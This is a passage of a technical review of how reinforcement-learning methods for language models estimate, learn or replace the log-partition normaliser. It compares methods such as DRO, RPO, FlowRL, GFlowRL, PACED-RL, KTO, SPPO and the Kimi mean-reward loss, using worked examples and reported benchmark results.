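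OAPL outperformed GRPO on three maths competitions. On a coding benchmark it matched DeepCoder, a model trained with a modified GRPO, using about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. Ritter and colleagues didn't run OAPL with a plain mean reward in place of the log-mean-exp estimate, so the results support off-policy regression in general but are little evidence about that estimate.

### Correcting the bias with a jackknife

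In the methods so far, log Ẑ is a constant that the optimiser doesn't differentiate. Sabbaghi and colleagues study a case in which it is the objective itself. They want a model to keep its safety training when someone later fine-tunes it for another purpose, so they maximise the worst average reward among all policies within a certain KL divergence of the current one. The solution replaces the average reward with

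−λ log [average of exp(−r/λ) over responses from the current policy].

This is a soft value with the sign of the reward reversed and a temperature of λ, so low-reward responses dominate it. The average is over the policy being trained, so the normaliser changes with the policy, and an error in estimating it can still matter when the samples are fresh. The gradient is a ratio of two sample averages, and its bias is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of responses in a group. This is a concern because groups typically have only 4 to 16 responses.

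Their correction is the jackknife, an old statistical technique that estimates a bias by leaving out one sample at a time. Let log Ẑ₋ⱼ be the estimate without response j. The corrected value is

N · log Ẑ − (N − 1) · [mean of log Ẑ₋ⱼ over all j].

If the bias of log Ẑ is c/N, each leave-one-out estimate has a bias of c/(N − 1). The formula multiplies the first by N and the second by N − 1, then subtracts, so the bias becomes c − c = 0. The remaining bias, from higher-order terms, shrinks in proportion to 1/N². The correction reuses the rewards already in the group, so it needs no new responses.

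During safety training, models with and without the jackknife correction had similar reward curves. After later fine-tuning, however, the model trained without the correction gave more harmful answers to unsafe requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark. A small error in the normaliser can thus leave training metrics almost unchanged and still affect how the model behaves later. This is only one comparison, in a setting where the normaliser is the objective, so we can't infer from it whether methods that use log Ẑ as a regression target would benefit as much.

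The running example suggests that they would benefit only where the estimate was already good. With eight samples of the easy prompt, the jackknife reduces the bias of log Ẑ from −0.008 to 0.001. On the hard prompt, it raises the average estimate from 0.61 to 1.07, still far below the true value of 5.4. If all eight responses fail, the full estimate and every leave-one-out estimate are 0, so the corrected estimate is also 0. If one succeeds, the corrected estimate is 14.0, although log Z can't exceed 10 when the highest reward is 1.

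## Can a neural network learn the normaliser for each prompt?

Sampling estimates the normaliser from scratch for every prompt. A neural network could instead predict log Z(x) from the prompt, using what it has learned from similar prompts. This would help most when each prompt has only one response, because cancelling the normaliser by subtraction requires at least two responses, and estimating it well by averaging requires several.

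Several methods train a network alongside the policy to learn the normaliser for each prompt. For much of training, though, the value that best fits the data is closer to the average reward than to the soft value.

### A value network beside the policy

Chatbot users are more likely to give one reply a thumbs up or down than to compare two replies. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for such data. It trains the policy and a second network, V(x), which predicts the soft value. Both minimise the pointwise regression loss

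½ (r(x,y) − V(x) − β ℓ(y))²,

averaged over a fixed dataset of prompts, responses and rewards, where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio.

Richemond and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero and the data cover every response the reference policy can produce, the learned value must equal β log Z(x). A value that is too high can't be offset by log-ratios that are too low, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one, as with REBEL. Training therefore doesn't need an extra constraint to link the two networks.

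The error on one response is e = r − V − βℓ. Gradient descent moves the value network along e∇V and the policy along βe∇log π. If the reward is higher than the two networks predict, both the prompt's value and the response's probability rise. In practice, Richemond and colleagues divided the policy's step by β, which worked better.

The DRO experiments used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. The main baseline was KTO, which also learns from responses rated one at a time. In comparisons judged by a language model, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller T5 model and 57.5% with the larger one.

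In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate policy and value networks, but only 55.5% with one network for both. With separate networks but a single value for each batch, the win rate was 72.1%, 4.5 points lower than when the value could differ between prompts in a batch.

These conditions made the normaliser relatively easy to learn. The rewards had a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset, and β was also 1. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with that standard deviation, its soft value is only 0.5 above its mean reward. At β = 0.1 the gap would be 5, and DRO's win rate fell from 78.9% to 70.5% at that setting. The normaliser may have been harder to learn, which could have contributed to the drop, but lowering β also weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

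### What the network learns during training

Before the policy reaches its optimum, the best-fitting value is different. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to V(x) to zero gives

best-fitting value = average of r − βℓ over the training responses.

If the responses come from the reference policy, the best-fitting value is the mean reward plus β · KL(π_ref‖π). If they come from the current policy, it is the mean reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), which is the objective J(π). Some methods reset the reference to the current policy at every step. The log-ratios then start each step at zero, so the best-fitting value is the current success rate.

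The table shows the three cases for the hard prompt at β = 0.1, where the true soft value is 0.54.

| Current success rate | Responses from the reference | Responses from the current policy | Reference reset at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 99.6% (tilted policy) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.996 |

At the start of training, a perfectly fitted network outputs 0.01 in every case. With reference data, its output is still only 0.07 when the policy solves the prompt half the time. The network can't supply the normaliser in advance, because its training target approaches the soft value only as the policy approaches the tilted policy.

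Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong value. If V is wrong for the policy it produces, the error in log π(y|x) is at most 2/β times the largest value of

|best-fitting value − V(x)| · |1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x)|,

where μ is the policy that generated the data. The second factor is zero when π equals μ, which agrees with the earlier result that on-policy training tolerates a wrong normaliser. With stored data it can be large, as in the earlier example where an estimate that was too low limited the success rate on the hard prompt to about 22%.

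### The case against a value network

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, argue that DRO's value network is unstable on off-policy data, since errors in the value bias the policy and the two networks must learn together. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), drops the network and computes

Ẑ(x) = Σⱼ π_ref(yⱼ|x) exp(r(x,yⱼ)/β)

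over the responses to x in the dataset. It then fits each log-ratio to r/β − log Ẑ(x).

The formula has the same form as the definition of Z(x) but includes only a few of its terms. Suppose a prompt has two stored responses and β = 1. The better one has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −60, and the worse one has a reward of 0 and a reference log-probability of −40. Then log Ẑ is about −40, although the true log Z must lie between 0 and 1 if all rewards do. The target log-ratios are about 41 and 40, so the target log-probabilities are about −19 and almost 0, which assigns nearly all the probability to the worse response.

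RPO's targets generally sum to one over the stored responses alone. When a prompt has only one stored response, its reward cancels and its target probability is 1, even if a user rated it badly. If the responses came from the reference policy, the right estimate of the normaliser would be the plain average of exp(r/β), because multiplying each term by π_ref counts the reference probabilities twice.

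RPO nevertheless did well in tests on Flan-T5 models. One judge model preferred it to DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons, and another in 65% to 75%. Both judges preferred full RPO to a version without Ẑ more than 90% of the time. If the code follows the printed formula, though, RPO largely imitates the stored responses, and imitating well-written answers may explain much of this gain. In that case, the ablation is weak evidence of whether Ẑ is accurate.

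The objection to joint training also looks overstated. In DRO's tests, raising the value network's learning rate by a factor of 50 changed the win rate by only about two points. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that RPO can't extrapolate beyond the responses it was trained on, and suggest a learned approximation as a possible remedy.

### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

The GFlowNet literature arrived at almost the same loss by another route. Imagine an amount of fluid, Z(x), entering at the prompt and dividing at each token according to the policy's probabilities. The amount that reaches response y is Z(x) · π(y|x), and it should equal π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and squaring the difference gives the trajectory-balance loss,

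(log Z_φ(x) + ℓ(y) − r(x,y)/β)²,

where φ stands for the parameters of the network that predicts log Z. Multiplied by β²/2, this is DRO's loss with V = β log Z_φ.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to long mathematical and coding solutions, using responses the model generates during training. The normaliser network has three layers and starts from random weights. Its input is the average of the language model's final hidden states over the prompt's tokens, and its output is one number.

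Three changes adapt the loss to long responses:

- They divide the log-ratio by the response's length, |y|, because the gradients otherwise exploded on solutions of up to 8,000 tokens.
- They standardise the rewards within each group of eight responses to a prompt, so the standardised reward r̂ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- They multiply the loss by a clipped importance weight, w, the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when the model generated it.

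The full loss is

w · (log Z_φ(x) + ℓ(y)/|y| − r̂/β)².

Their inverse temperature of 15 corresponds to β = 0.067. If e now denotes the bracketed quantity, the gradient is 2we∇log Z_φ for the normaliser network and 2we∇log π/|y| for the policy.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%. Removing the importance weights cut the smaller model's FlowRL score to 26.7%. FlowRL also beat both baselines on coding, and a judge model rated its solutions to competition problems nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

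Zhu and colleagues varied the importance weights and β but left the normaliser network in place, so these gains don't show whether it helped.

### Replacing the network with noise

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's normaliser network with random noise. At each training step, they drew log Z from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the network's usual outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average maths accuracy was 36.19% with noise and 35.61% with the learned normaliser.

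Liu and colleagues also found severe instability in FlowRL's public training log. The gradient norm exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps, first at step 106, and peaked near 10^17. The median norm was about 1,100, whereas GRPO's norm averaged 0.24. Liu and colleagues argue that training is unstable because the normaliser network starts from random weights and must learn within a few hundred steps, while the policy needs only a small refinement in that time.

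The noise result has some weaknesses. The FlowRL scores in the comparison match the original paper to two decimal places on every benchmark, so they appear to be copied from it rather than taken from a new run. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt during training, while Liu and colleagues list 16, and the two papers used different sampling settings for evaluation. The averages are similar, but noise scored 8 points higher on one benchmark and 5 points lower on another.

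With the 32-billion-parameter model, the score was 44.7% with noise and 48.4% with the learned normaliser. That comparison seems to have the same weakness, but it suggests that the network may sometimes help.

### GFlowRL's estimator

GFlowRL replaces the network with the average of r/β − ℓ over the responses already sampled for the prompt, and treats this average as a constant when computing the gradient. The average is the same group mean that the paired and group losses subtract. Its expected value equals the output of a perfectly fitted network trained on the current policy's responses.

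Liu and colleagues prove that if their loss is used without length normalisation or clipping and reaches zero, the policy is the tilted policy and the group mean equals log Z(x). They note that this doesn't guarantee that training will reach zero loss.

GFlowRL keeps FlowRL's division of the log-ratio by response length, which makes the target much sharper. If every response has L tokens, the temperature is effectively β/L. With the default β = 0.125 and 1,000-token responses, that is 0.000125, and the tilted policy puts almost all its probability on correct answers. As printed, the formulas divide the log-ratio by length in the loss but not in the group mean, so subtracting the mean doesn't centre the errors exactly.

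Before the update, the method also limits the error on each response to a range around zero, with a looser limit above zero than below. Liu and colleagues say the looser upper limit leaves more room to raise the probability of correct solutions. In their formulas, however, a positive error lowers a response's probability, so the looser limit appears to leave more room to lower probabilities instead.

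GFlowRL scored higher than FlowRL and GRPO on maths and code:

| Test | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six maths benchmarks, 7B model | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Six maths benchmarks, 32B model | 38.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, 7B model | 32.8% | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| Codeforces rating, 7B model | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |
| HumanEval+, 7B model | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.9% |

A 14-billion-parameter version reached a Codeforces rating of 2,048, compared with about 1,904 for FlowRL at the same size. Training was also stable on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. On the larger one, with 235 billion parameters, the method averaged 83.4% on maths after 30 steps, while GRPO averaged 82.4% after 100. FlowRL did not converge on either model, or on a task in which a model learns to elicit harmful answers from other models.

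Most of the gain on 7B maths seems to come from clipping. Without it, GFlowRL scored 37.0%, only 0.8 points above random noise and 1.4 above FlowRL. The group mean has a clearer advantage in stability, since the average gradient norm was only 0.6 even without clipping.

Two other results are harder to interpret. Flow of Reasoning, an earlier method that learns a single log Z for all prompts, scored 29.5%, and a run labelled "ConstantLogZ" scored 25.3%, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. A constant is noise with zero variance, so there is no theoretical reason for it to score 11 points lower than noise with a similar mean. The main text also seems to cite this run as a test of the variance loss that Zhang, Rainone and colleagues used for scheduling, so it is unclear what the run tested.

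### Why noise could do so little harm

The on-policy result explains most of it. A random log Z is independent of the response, so its effect on the policy's update averages to zero when responses come from the current policy. Zhu and colleagues' own theory implies the same. They prove that the trajectory-balance gradient on fresh responses matches the gradient of a KL divergence, whatever the value of Z_φ(x).

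FlowRL reuses each batch for several updates, so the responses come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Multiplying by the importance weight π/π_old turns an average over these responses into an average over responses from the current policy π, so the effect of the noise is again zero on average. The correction is only approximate because FlowRL clips the weights.

The noise was also small compared with the reward term. Its standard deviation was 1, so it added little to the errors. If half the responses in a group are correct, r̂/β is +15 for the correct ones and −15 for the rest. If one in eight is correct, the values are about +40 and −6.

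Standardising the rewards also left the network almost nothing to learn. Every group has a mean reward of zero, so the best-fitting log Z_φ starts at zero for the easy, hard and rare prompts. During training it changes only by the average log-ratio per token, which is normally small. The noise therefore replaced a network whose ideal output was nearly the same for every prompt.

Dividing by length does let one effect through. With an error of ε in log Z, the average gradient contains

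2ε · ∇(average of 1/|y| under the policy).

This is zero only if training can't change the lengths of the responses. Overestimates favour longer responses, and underestimates favour shorter ones. Zero-mean noise would cancel over many steps, but a persistent error would not.

### Using the network to predict accuracy

Kim and colleagues' method, PACED-RL, has a different use for the normaliser network: choosing which prompts to train on. Prompts that the model solves about half the time are the most informative, but finding them normally requires generating many responses and discarding some prompts.

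PACED-RL takes the trajectory-balance loss and replaces the fixed reference with π_old, the policy that generated the current batch. The rewards are 0 or 1. Minimising the loss over log Z_φ gives their Proposition 4.1, which we can rearrange as

β log Z_φ(x) = success rate of π_old + β · KL(π_old‖π).

The proposition is correct, but the paper's name for the left side, the "optimal partition function", is misleading because the left side is the value that best fits the current policy. The KL term stays close to zero during training; Kim and colleagues' measurements, averaged over prompts, were below 0.004. The term would have to be 0.53 for the fitted value to equal the soft value on the hard prompt at β = 0.1, so the network learns the success rate instead.

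It helps the method that the network has not learned the real normaliser. PACED-RL selects the prompts whose predicted value is closest to 0.5. At its setting of β = 0.05, a prompt with a true soft value of 0.5 has a success rate of about 1 in 22,000, so with the real normaliser PACED-RL would select prompts on which nearly every response fails.

Predicting the values for the whole dataset took 0.035 seconds with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, compared with 308 seconds for a full training step. The predictions were useful but rough. Their correlation with observed accuracy rose above 0.5 after about 20 steps. When a small edit made one of two similar problems harder, the network identified the harder one 65% to 70% of the time.

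PACED-RL also stores correct responses and reuses them, giving priority to prompts on which predicted and observed accuracy differ most. Kim and colleagues expect this to calibrate the network better. But the stored responses are all correct, so training the network on them should also raise its predictions.

The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. LILO also finds prompts with a success rate near one half, but does so by generating four times as many responses.

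| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | 27.1% | 36.5% |
| GRPO | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| LILO | 31.2% | 40.1% |
| PACED-RL | 32.1% | 40.1% |

Without the stored responses, PACED-RL scored 30.2% on the smaller model. FlowRL scored below GRPO in these tests. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite, but they used different models, training data and length limits.

### Do the two findings conflict?

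The two papers mostly concern different uses of the same network. Liu and colleagues tested whether its output helps inside the policy's loss, where on-policy training makes a wrong value harmless on average. PACED-RL also uses the output to choose which prompts to train on, before generating any responses. Random numbers would be useless for that choice because they contain no information about a prompt's difficulty.

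Kim and colleagues' own results support Liu and colleagues on the first use. When they replaced FlowRL's network with an average over each prompt's responses, FlowRL learned faster and scored higher. PACED-RL did better still, which they take as evidence for learning the normaliser explicitly. But PACED-RL also chooses its prompts, reuses old responses and resets the reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value used in the loss.

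The papers disagree about whether a small network can learn anything useful in a few hundred steps. PACED-RL's correlations suggest it can. Kim and colleagues trained their network with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while the only rate Zhu and colleagues report is 10⁻⁶. PACED-RL's rewards of 0 and 1 also preserve the differences in success rate between prompts, whereas FlowRL's standardised rewards remove them.

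A more direct test would keep PACED-RL's network for choosing prompts but put noise in the policy's loss. If accuracy stayed the same, the network would be helping only through the choice of prompts. The test would have to leave out the stored responses because they are off-policy, and an error in the normaliser can change the target when the data are off-policy.

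## What happens when a constant or the mean reward replaces the normaliser?

A developer can avoid both repeated sampling and an extra network by replacing log Z(x) with either one constant for all prompts or the mean reward of the responses already sampled for each prompt. Both options require almost no extra computation. When training is on-policy, either replacement only adds noise. When training is off-policy, either one changes the target policy by an amount that depends on the prompt.

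### One constant for every prompt

If a constant c replaces log Z(x) in pointwise regression, the target for the log-ratio ℓ(y) becomes

r(x,y)/β − c = [r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)] + [log Z(x) − c].

The first bracket is the exact target, and the second is an error that is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts. For the three prompts in the running example, the constant with the smallest squared error is the average of their log Z values, 5.49.

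| Prompt | Correct: exact target | Correct: target with the constant | Incorrect: exact target | Incorrect: target with the constant | Sum of target probabilities with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 4.5 | −9.9 | −5.5 | 82 |
| Hard | 4.6 | 4.5 | −5.4 | −5.5 | 0.92 |
| Rare | 8.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | −5.5 | 0.013 |

The constant happens to suit the hard prompt. On the easy prompt, it sets a target of making correct answers 91 times as likely, although they already have 90% of the probability. On the rare prompt, the targets account for only about 1% of the probability, and the loss barely constrains how the rest is distributed.

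With a fixed c, prompt offsets also no longer cancel. Adding 0.5 to every reward for one prompt raises all its targets by 5 nats, whereas the exact targets would not change. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine such offsets, so part of the training signal would be arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues warn in their scheduling paper that a wrong log Z can change the direction of the gradient. Suppose a few answers to the easy prompt earn a partial reward of 0.7. The exact target for these answers is −2.9, so training should make them less likely, but the constant gives them a target of +1.5, which makes them more likely.

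Richemond and colleagues measured the loss in performance most clearly. They found that DRO's win rate fell by 4.5 points when it shared one value across each batch. The drop could be larger at temperatures below their β of 1.

In on-policy training, a shared constant is only a poor baseline. *BASIS* (2026) criticises REINFORCE++ for this, a reinforcement learning method that subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch from every reward. If a batch contains our three prompts in equal numbers, that mean is about 0.30. Each failure on the rare prompt then gets a weight of −0.30, although failure there is almost certain and carries almost no information.

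*Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a baseline in the GFlowRL experiments, defines Z separately for each problem's starting state and goal, although it is sometimes described as using one log Z for all problems. Because log Z is hard to learn accurately for a language model, the paper uses the variance loss from the scheduling work, with an average taken over a mini-batch of solutions. The normaliser cancels if those solutions all belong to one problem, but if the mini-batch mixes problems, or an implementation keeps a single learned log Z, every problem gets the same constant and the errors in the table appear.

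### KTO's reference point

KTO, the main baseline in the DRO tests, needs only a good or bad label for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With equal weights for good and bad responses, training maximises

σ(β(ℓ(y) − z₀)) for a good response, and σ(β(z₀ − ℓ(y))) for a bad one,

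where z₀ is the reference point. In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy on the same prompt.

This is not an estimate of log Z(x), but it would do a similar job. Since the soft value is the tilted policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, at the tilted policy

β(ℓ(y) − z₀) = r(x,y) − average reward under the tilted policy.

The normaliser and any prompt offset cancel. But this requires a separate z₀ for each prompt, and computing each one is slow because it means sampling from the policy during training.

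Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use one value for each small batch. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased. In the running example, the tilted policy's divergence ranges from 0.11 to 5.7 nats across the three prompts, so no shared value can be right for all of them.

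The error does less damage here than in regression because KTO has no target log-ratio. The optimiser treats z₀ as a constant, so z₀ affects only how strongly each response is pushed. The push is strongest when ℓ(y) equals z₀ and fades on either side. At β = 0.1, setting z₀ to zero changes the push by at most about a fifth anywhere between the reference policy and the tilted policies of the three prompts. But without a target, nothing stops training at the tilted policy. For fixed z₀, the loss keeps pushing up any response that people mark as good more often than bad.

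Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the reference point stays fixed, adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes the values KTO assigns to responses, but not the optimal policy or the predicted preferences. They see this as a possible advantage, since people may care about absolute quality, which comparisons don't measure. It also makes KTO sensitive to how strict annotators are. If they mark every answer on one topic as bad, KTO lowers the probability of all those answers.

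They tested the reference point on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

Removing z₀ lowered scores by about four points on each test, but by almost nothing on separate general knowledge and coding tests. KTO kept most of its lead over DPO without z₀. No run used a separate z₀ for each prompt, so the effect of sharing one is unknown. Ethayarajh and colleagues also advise setting z₀ to zero when the starting model has already been fine-tuned on the good responses, because the estimate soon approaches zero.

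### When the constant is also the mean reward

A constant is much safer if every prompt has the same mean reward. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, achieve this by using win rates. In each round of their method, SPPO, the model generates several responses per prompt and a preference model compares them. A response's reward is its probability of beating a random response from the current policy. As with IPO's scores, the average is ½ on every prompt. SPPO replaces log Z(x) with 1/(2β), so the target log-ratio is

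(win rate − ½)/β.

A response that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its probability.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant by supposing that each response beats any other with a probability of either 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss. Every response then wins about half its comparisons, and Z(x) approaches exp(1/(2β)). But then no response is better than any other overall, so there is nothing to learn. Their second argument is stronger: the soft value acts as a baseline, so another baseline can replace it. However, this is exact only for freshly sampled responses, and SPPO samples once per round and then trains on the stored responses.

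SPPO's constant is fairly accurate in the running example. With win rates as rewards and β = 0.1, the constant is 5, and the true log Z is 5.4 for the easy prompt, 5.9 for the hard one and 5.0 for the rare one. The largest possible error on any prompt is 2.7 nats.

SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 11 points, to 28.5%, and beat repeated rounds of DPO and IPO on several other benchmarks. Wu and colleagues credit the fixed targets, which pull a labelled winner above its original probability and a loser below it, whereas DPO controls only the gap between them. REBEL uses the same win rates but cancels log Z(x).

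### The mean reward in the Kimi models

Rewards from an automatic checker have a different mean on every prompt. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, subtract that mean. Their report describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi k1.5 model. Training proceeds in rounds, with the latest policy as the reference each time, a scheme called policy mirror descent. Du and colleagues start from the squared loss that contains log Z(x) and give its sampled estimate, but then replace the soft value with the average reward r̄ of the sampled responses. The loss for one response becomes

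(ℓ(y) − (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β)².

Moonshot later used the same approach for the trillion-parameter model *Kimi K2* (2025), according to Xu, Lu and colleagues' analysis of the method, *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026).

Subtracting the mean reward completely removes prompt offsets. Du and colleagues also point out that the soft value approaches the mean reward as β goes to infinity. But the approximation is poor at the low values of β that developers use. On the hard prompt, r̄/β underestimates the log normaliser by 0.007 nats at β = 1, by 5.3 at β = 0.1 and by 94 at β = 0.01.

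| Prompt | Correct: exact target | Correct: target with the mean reward | Incorrect: exact target | Incorrect: target with the mean reward | Sum of target probabilities with the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | −9.9 | −9.0 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 4.6 | 9.9 | −5.4 | −0.1 | 200 |
| Rare | 8.8 | 10.0 | −1.2 | −0.001 | 3.2 |

On the hard prompt, a target of 9.9 requires the policy to make correct answers about 20,000 times as likely. They start with 1% of the probability, so they would need a total probability of 199, which no policy can reach.

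The loss also differs from the group losses that cancel Z(x), which subtract the mean log-ratio as well as the mean reward. If the responses come from the reference policy, the average loss is

variance of (r/β − ℓ) + KL(π_ref‖π)².

The first term, the variance, is the group loss. The second term is the square of the average log-ratio, so using the mean reward in place of the normaliser adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data.

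### What the mean-reward loss converges to

Xu and colleagues work out which policy minimises the loss when there are unlimited responses and the policy can be any distribution. The problem is to bring each ℓ(y) as close as possible to its target while keeping the probabilities summing to one. A Lagrange multiplier for that condition gives, for every response,

ℓ(y) + κ · exp(ℓ(y)) = (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β,

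where κ is zero or positive and has one value for each prompt.

The update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ℓ(y)), so the response falls short of its target by κ times that factor. Under the exact update, all responses to a prompt would fall short of the mean-reward targets by the same amount. Here, the shortfall is largest for the responses whose probability grows most, and responses whose probability shrinks get close to their targets. Averaging the equation over reference responses shows that κ equals KL(π_ref‖π), where π is the new policy.

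To solve for ℓ(y), Xu and colleagues use the Lambert W function. W(z) is the number w for which w · exp(w) = z. The solution is

ℓ(y) = A/β − W(κ · exp(A/β)), with A = r(x,y) − r̄(x).

On the hard prompt at β = 0.1, κ is 0.26. Correct answers become 26 times as likely, which is 6.6 nats short of their target, while incorrect answers miss theirs by 0.2 nats. The table compares one full update of each kind.

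| Prompt | Correct answers multiplied by: exact | Correct answers multiplied by: mean reward | Incorrect answers divided by: exact | Incorrect answers divided by: mean reward | New success rate: exact | New success rate: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.11 | 1.11 | 19,824 | 8,100 | 99.9995% | 99.999% |
| Hard | 99.6 | 26 | 221 | 1.3 | 99.6% | 26% |
| Rare | 6,878 | 217 | 3.2 | 1.02 | 69% | 2.2% |

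Using the mean reward makes little practical difference on the easy prompt but a large one on the other two. Correct answers gain less probability than they should, even though their targets are too high. Nearly all the reference responses are wrong and have targets close to zero, so the loss mostly keeps their probabilities about the same, which leaves little probability for the correct ones.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the result is also equivalent to a change of temperature. The probability of every correct answer changes by one factor and that of every incorrect answer by another, so the new policy is a tilted policy for some β. This effective β is 0.11 on the easy prompt, 0.28 on the hard one and 0.19 on the rare one, although the developer chose 0.1 for all three.

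### A hidden penalty that depends on the success rate

Xu and colleagues prove that the same policy maximises an ordinary objective with two penalties:

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − (λ/2β) · χ²(π‖π_ref), with λ = κβ².

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average over reference responses of (π/π_ref − 1)². Because it squares the growth factor π/π_ref, it penalises large increases much more heavily than KL does. On the hard prompt, the exact update has a χ² of 98. With the weight that applies there, the penalty would be about 1.25, more than the largest possible gain in reward. *χPO*, an earlier method for offline preference data, combines the same two divergences. Xu and colleagues describe the mean-reward loss as an online version of χPO whose weight adapts to the rewards.

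For 0/1 rewards and a success rate of p, they show that λ/β approaches p(1 − p) as β goes to zero. The χ² penalty therefore remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished. Suppose an update raises the success rate from p to q. The χ² divergence is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty is about (q − p)²/2. Moving slightly more probability to correct answers raises the reward by 1 and the penalty by q − p per unit moved. The net incentive is therefore 1 − (q − p), which falls to p as q approaches 1.

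When p is small, there is therefore little incentive to move the remaining probability from incorrect to correct answers. In this limit, the mean-reward update multiplies the probability of incorrect answers by about exp(−p/β), whereas the exact update multiplies it by exp(−1/β)/p. For correct answers, both updates approach the maximum possible factor of 1/p, but the mean-reward update stays much further below it when p is small.

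These formulas apply when β is well below the success rate. At β = 0.1, they work on the easy prompt but not on the hard and rare ones. They give the growth of correct answers as about 10 on the hard prompt and 11 on the rare one, while the full equation gives 26 and 217.

The mean-reward loss makes the model learn more slowly from prompts it usually fails, though the slowdown fades as the model improves. Repeated rounds make up for much of the slowdown. If each round reaches its optimum and the next starts from there, the success rate on the hard prompt goes from 1% to 26%, then 95%, then nearly 100%. On the rare prompt it goes from 0.01% to 2.2%, 38% and 99%. The exact update needs one round for the hard prompt and two for the rare one. A few extra rounds seem worthwhile if they make training more stable. But this assumes that the samples include enough correct answers to learn from, which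 they would not on the rare prompt with any ordinary number of samples.

### Estimating from sixteen responses

The exact update requires knowing Z(x). Xu and colleagues compare the mean-reward loss with a variant that estimates log Z(x) from 16 responses per prompt. Both use leave-one-out estimates.

Suppose one of 16 responses to the hard prompt is correct and β is 0.1. The mean-reward and estimated-normaliser methods both give the correct response a target of 10 nats, because the other 15 all failed. For each incorrect response, the other 15 include the success. Its target is −0.67 nats with the mean reward, which would roughly halve the response's probability, and −7.3 nats with the estimated normaliser, which would divide it by about 1,500. If all 16 had failed, both methods would have set every target to zero, so these reductions are due to a single lucky sample.

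The next table gives the root-mean-square error in the value each method subtracts, at β = 0.1 with 15 samples. The error for the mean reward is measured against the true mean reward, not log Z(x).

| Prompt | Error in estimated log Z (nats) | Error in estimated mean reward, divided by β (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 5.1 | 0.26 |
| Rare | 1.2 | 0.03 |

The estimated normaliser is more precise than the mean reward on the easy prompt. When the success rate is high, log Z depends on the logarithm of the observed rate, which changes slowly, while dividing the mean reward by a small β magnifies its error. With enough samples, the two errors are equal when the success rate equals β, and log Z has the smaller error at higher rates.

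In Xu and colleagues' theory, the critical number of samples is near 1/p, where p is the prompt's success rate. The squared error in the target can be as large as 1/β² below this threshold and shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)/(pn) above it, where n is the number of samples. Sixteen samples are enough to pass the threshold on prompts with success rates above about 6%. The hard prompt needs well over 100, and the rare prompt well over 10,000.

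With that many samples, the variant with the estimated normaliser should do better. It comes close to the exact update, which takes the hard prompt to 99.6% in one round instead of 26%. More samples also help the mean-reward loss, but only by bringing it closer to its own, slower solution. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's success rate but leave this for future work.

### Results on competition maths

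Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 17,000 maths problems. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems and was then updated 16 times before writing new answers. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, so a given β here corresponds to β/2 in the running example.

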